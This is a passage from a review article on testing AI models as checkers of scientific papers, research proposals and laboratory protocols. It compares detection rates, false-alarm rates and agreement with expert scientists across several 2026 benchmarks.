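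The planted errors were subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a difference in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body. A clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100. Three AI models from different companies judged whether each review had found the planted error.

One of the twelve systems in the test was the team's own reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, which works more like deep verification than the others do. It pulls out individual statements and checks each one separately. It fetches the cited paper to check a citation, uses computer algebra to check an equation, and writes and runs code to check a number. Other models read the whole paper for general problems. Unlike deep verification, SKEPTHICAL doesn't break assumptions into sub-assumptions or identify which ones the core claim depends on.

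The team also gave single models two kinds of instruction. The short one was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, which is holistic judging at its plainest. The detailed one ran to 978 lines and combined the instructions for SKEPTHICAL's various parts. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, received the same two. These are the detection rates for some of the systems:

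| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, shorter detailed instructions | 68.9% | 76.1% |

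Detailed instructions, without any separate checks, raised Claude's detection rate by 17 points in astrophysics and 28 in machine learning. SKEPTHICAL added 17 more points in astrophysics but only about 4 in machine learning. With the long instructions, it led GPT-5.5 by 9 points in astrophysics. When the team shortened the instructions, that lead fell to less than 2 points, well within the margin of error.

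SKEPTHICAL also made more calls to models than a single reviewer does, and used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test a panel of models with the same budget and no separate checks, and they say they can't attribute the gains to SKEPTHICAL's design alone.

The strongest evidence for separate checks comes from citation errors. SKEPTHICAL caught 47 per cent of them in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27 per cent. Claude Code could also have fetched the cited papers, but according to its records it never did. In machine learning, SKEPTHICAL caught 53 per cent, which was no better than Claude or GPT-5.5 did from memory with the detailed instructions, probably because the models know that literature well. Fetching the evidence helped where the model didn't already have it, which fits the fact-checking experiments in which splitting helped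 only when each piece came with its own evidence.

The pattern was reversed for numerical errors. Claude Code caught 91 per cent of those in astrophysics by writing short programs, and SKEPTHICAL's dedicated module caught 80 per cent. With the one-sentence instruction, Claude Code wrote no programs and its detection rate dropped to 42 per cent, so it evidently needs to be told to use its tools.

The clean copies show how often the systems raised false objections. SKEPTHICAL raised about seven objections per clean paper. The judges called three of them clearly false in astrophysics (2.8 per cent) and four in machine learning (4.0 per cent). The others pointed to real problems in the original papers or to matters the judges couldn't settle. These percentages are shares of the objections, not of the correct statements in the papers, so they can't be used directly in the earlier calculation of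 false alarms.

Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Across the systems built on leading models, the judges found 30 per cent of mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning, compared with 3 per cent of general objections. SKEPTHICAL may have had an advantage, because the team used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false. A mistake in that module could produce a false objection and then confirm it.

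### Flawed research proposals

A proposal has no results to check, so its checker has to judge whether the plan could support the claim. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tampered ML* with 1,858 pairs of proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a well-regarded machine-learning paper. The other is the same text with one flaw added, such as a second difference between the groups being compared, or a measure that doesn't fit the claim. The proposals are about 1,050 words long, and half of the edits changed less than 2 per cent of the words.

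The model had to choose the sounder of two proposals, and got credit only if it chose correctly with the proposals in both orders. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43 per cent, although it was right 66 per cent of the time when the researchers counted each order separately. In one example, a model called a design's omission of failures from its success rate a red flag, but praised the same omission when the proposals appeared in the opposite order.

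Choosing between two nearly identical proposals is easier than checking one, because the difference shows where to look. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had models score each proposal by itself. Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in 68.8 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This figure better reflects real checking, where the checker has only one proposal.

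Some of the misses are due to the test itself. Graduate-level reviewers examined a sample of pairs, and the team estimates from their verdicts that 86 per cent of the planted flaws are real and consequential. Of the reviewed pairs that the three strongest models in an early round all got wrong, only 66 per cent were valid. In many of the invalid pairs, the reviewers thought the edited design was a legitimate alternative. The team had also removed pairs that were easy for several models, which lowers every score.

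The models' explanations are more informative than the scores. Often a model noticed the flaw and then excused it. One model saw that a design's captions leaked information, but preferred that design because it was open about the leak. Others accepted a flawed choice because it was common practice, or repeated the proposal's justification for it. Hiding the proposal from the judge is meant to prevent this kind of persuasion, but the team didn't test this.

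The team also tested a method between split and holistic judging. For 896 hard pairs, they gave the model separate reviews of the two designs, with the problems sorted by severity, before it chose. This improved the accuracy of both models they tried, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is the closest these proposal tests come to comparing split and holistic judging, but the improvement could have other causes. The reviews gave the model extra analysis to read, and another of the team's experiments showed that accuracy rises when a model does more reasoning of any kind. The hard pairs were also ones that at least one of three models, including these two, had already failed. If the baseline scores came from those same attempts, a second attempt would look better even without the reviews.

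Telling the model which category of flaw to look for helped more than the reviews did. A checker in real use wouldn't be told the category, but it could look for each one in turn, which would produce more false alarms.

*SoundnessBench* measures those false alarms on 1,099 proposals extracted from real conference submissions, with the results removed. Conference reviewers had rated the methods of 641 papers as sound and those of 458 as unsound. Twelve models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each proposal as a whole and gave one verdict. The benchmark's developers tried an ordinary prompt and a strict one with instructions to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong.

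| Prompt | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 8.2% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models approved 74 per cent of the unsound proposals. The strict prompt cut this to about 20 per cent, but it also made the models reject nearly two thirds of the sound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was about 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so on average the strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling the two apart. At these rates, 47 per cent of the proposals that fail the strict check are unsound, compared with 42 per cent of all the proposals.

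The strict prompt affected individual models very differently, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the ordinary prompt, but with the strict one it rejected every proposal in the set. Claude Opus 4.6 improved. It rejected 28 per cent of the unsound proposals and 3 per cent of the sound ones with the ordinary prompt, and 72 and 34 per cent with the strict one. A prompt tuned on one model may therefore be useless on another.

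The labels are questionable because the conference reviewers had read complete papers, and the results may have influenced how they judged the methods. The developers therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. By the researchers' labels, the models approved 64.8 per cent of the unsound proposals, which is lower but still most of them. A model could also get full credit for rejecting an unsound proposal for the wrong reason. Nobody has run a split check on this set, though it would take fairly little work and would show whether splitting widens the gap between the two columns.

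### Errors in laboratory protocols

Biology and chemistry proposals usually contain a protocol, the list of laboratory steps to follow. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 2,649 short biological protocols, about half with planted errors. They also trained a small model, BioPRM, to find such errors.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Faulty protocols caught | Correct protocols flagged |
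|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 79.6% | 9.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about one correct step in ten and half of the correct protocols, although no protocol in the set has more than seven steps and a full proposal has many more statements. BioPRM did much better, but it had trained on more than 22,000 protocols from the same sources, with errors planted in the same way, so it may have learned patterns in how the errors were planted as well as the biology. The published precision of the three general models doesn't match their other figures for the full test set. They may have been tested on a slightly different selection of protocols, and small differences between their results and BioPRM's mean little.

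BioPRM had the most trouble with steps that rely on something no earlier step has provided, catching and correctly labelling 49 per cent of these errors. A checker can't find such an error by reading the step alone, because the problem is what's missing before it. When Shao and colleagues kept an earlier version of BioPRM from using its summary of the whole protocol, its F1 score for finding wrong steps fell from 76.4 to 73.2. The drop is modest, partly because the model could still read the preceding steps, but it suggests that hiding the rest of the text makes errors harder to find when the statements are instructions that depend on one another.

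*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the same model with and without staged checking. The system marks suspicious parts of a protocol, proposes a repair, checks the repair against the original, and tries again if the check fails, up to 12 times. The planted errors include wrong temperatures, deleted steps, vague amounts and steps that contradict each other. The researchers also collected 259 errors that student teams made in protocols for iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition, and had experts correct them. The table gives the share of errors whose type DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified.

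| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000 planted errors | 259 natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| With staged checking | 66.9% | 54.4% |
| With staged checking and notes from practice cases | 77.6% | 76.8% |

Staged checking helped with both kinds of error, but it also gave the model up to a dozen attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Using a better model helped nearly as much, with Claude Opus 5 averaging 64.9 per cent on the planted errors without any stages. Because each test protocol contained an error, the experiment can't show how often the system would change something that was already right.

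Naming the type of an error proved easier than fixing it. The full system identified the error type for 94 per cent of deleted steps, but its repairs to them scored only 44 out of 100 for quality. A checker that can't find the right repair could easily mislabel a fixable error as fatal.

A machine can score low and still do as well as a person. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test built from 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories, in versions that aren't available online. The scientists introduced realistic mistakes, described how the experiment then failed, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve experts with doctorates took the test, and a score of 36.4 per cent beat about four fifths of them. Every model OpenAI tried in 2025 scored lower. Models have improved a great deal since, but the experts' scores show how hard it is to find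 a practical mistake in a written protocol, even for someone who knows that the experiment failed.

### Planted and natural errors

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on the students' mistakes than on planted ones until it had notes to work from. Llama showed a similar gap on school mathematics.

Planted errors can be easier to find partly because the new text may read oddly, which a reviewer could notice without understanding the science. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had AI models plant 1,164 contradictions in conference papers and asked people to read 50 of them in context. The readers said that 34 per cent of those 50 didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

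A planted error can also contradict text that nobody changed. Teo and colleagues mapped how the statements in each paper support one another, and found that reviewers caught more of the contradictions close to the paper's main claim. Errors there are the most likely to be fatal, but they may also be easier to catch, because a paper typically repeats its main claim in the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. An error near that claim can therefore contradict several other sentences, while a changed detail in the methods may contradict none.

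When an AI system writes a proposal around a false premise, the rest of the proposal usually agrees with that premise, so there is no contradiction to find. If the liver proposal is wrong that the scar-forming cells carry R, its choice of drug, plan and predictions will all depend on the same error. The only way to catch the error is to check the premise against facts from outside the proposal, which deep verification tries to do. Tests with planted contradictions therefore favour a reviewer who sees the whole text and may underrate a judge who sees one statement at a time. A holistic reviewer who scores well on such a test could still miss most false premises.

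Collections of natural errors have other problems. Xi and colleagues discuss several built from withdrawn papers. The withdrawal notes often don't identify the exact error, and the papers may contain other, unreported errors. One team did a lot of checking by hand to produce a small test of 91 usable errors in 83 papers. Such collections also contain only errors that somebody noticed, and the ones that everybody missed could be quite different.

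### Do the checkers agree with scientists?

Another way to test a checker is to compare its ratings with those of experts. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They asked scientists who had written 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate AI-written hypotheses about the questions in their own papers, and 6,749 took part. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue the idea.

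Three AI judges rated the same hypotheses on the same scales. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale, even when the judge could search the web. A correlation of 0.35 means the judge's ratings account for about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists'. The judges agreed most with the scientists on the probability that a hypothesis is true, the scale most relevant to finding errors.

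The scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Asking the judges to use extreme scores made little difference. The models in *SoundnessBench* showed the same leniency with the ordinary prompt. But leniency alone can't explain the low correlation, because a judge who gave every idea two points too many would still rank the ideas correctly.

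The scientists' ratings aren't ground truth either. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and considered them more likely to be true. They may well be right, since they know the subject, but some of it could be loyalty to their own ideas. Bao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on the ratings, and it predicted the scientists' preferences better than the leading judges or the scientists' colleagues did. Training a model this way teaches it what scientists like, which is useful for choosing ideas but could lead a checker to repeat the scientists' mistakes.

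Newer models agree with experts much more closely. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, which was also the quality the experts agreed on least. A checker's agreement with experts is therefore a poor measure of whether it finds unsound reasoning. A better test would be to record the errors it reports in real proposals before anyone runs the experiments, then count how many the experiments confirm.
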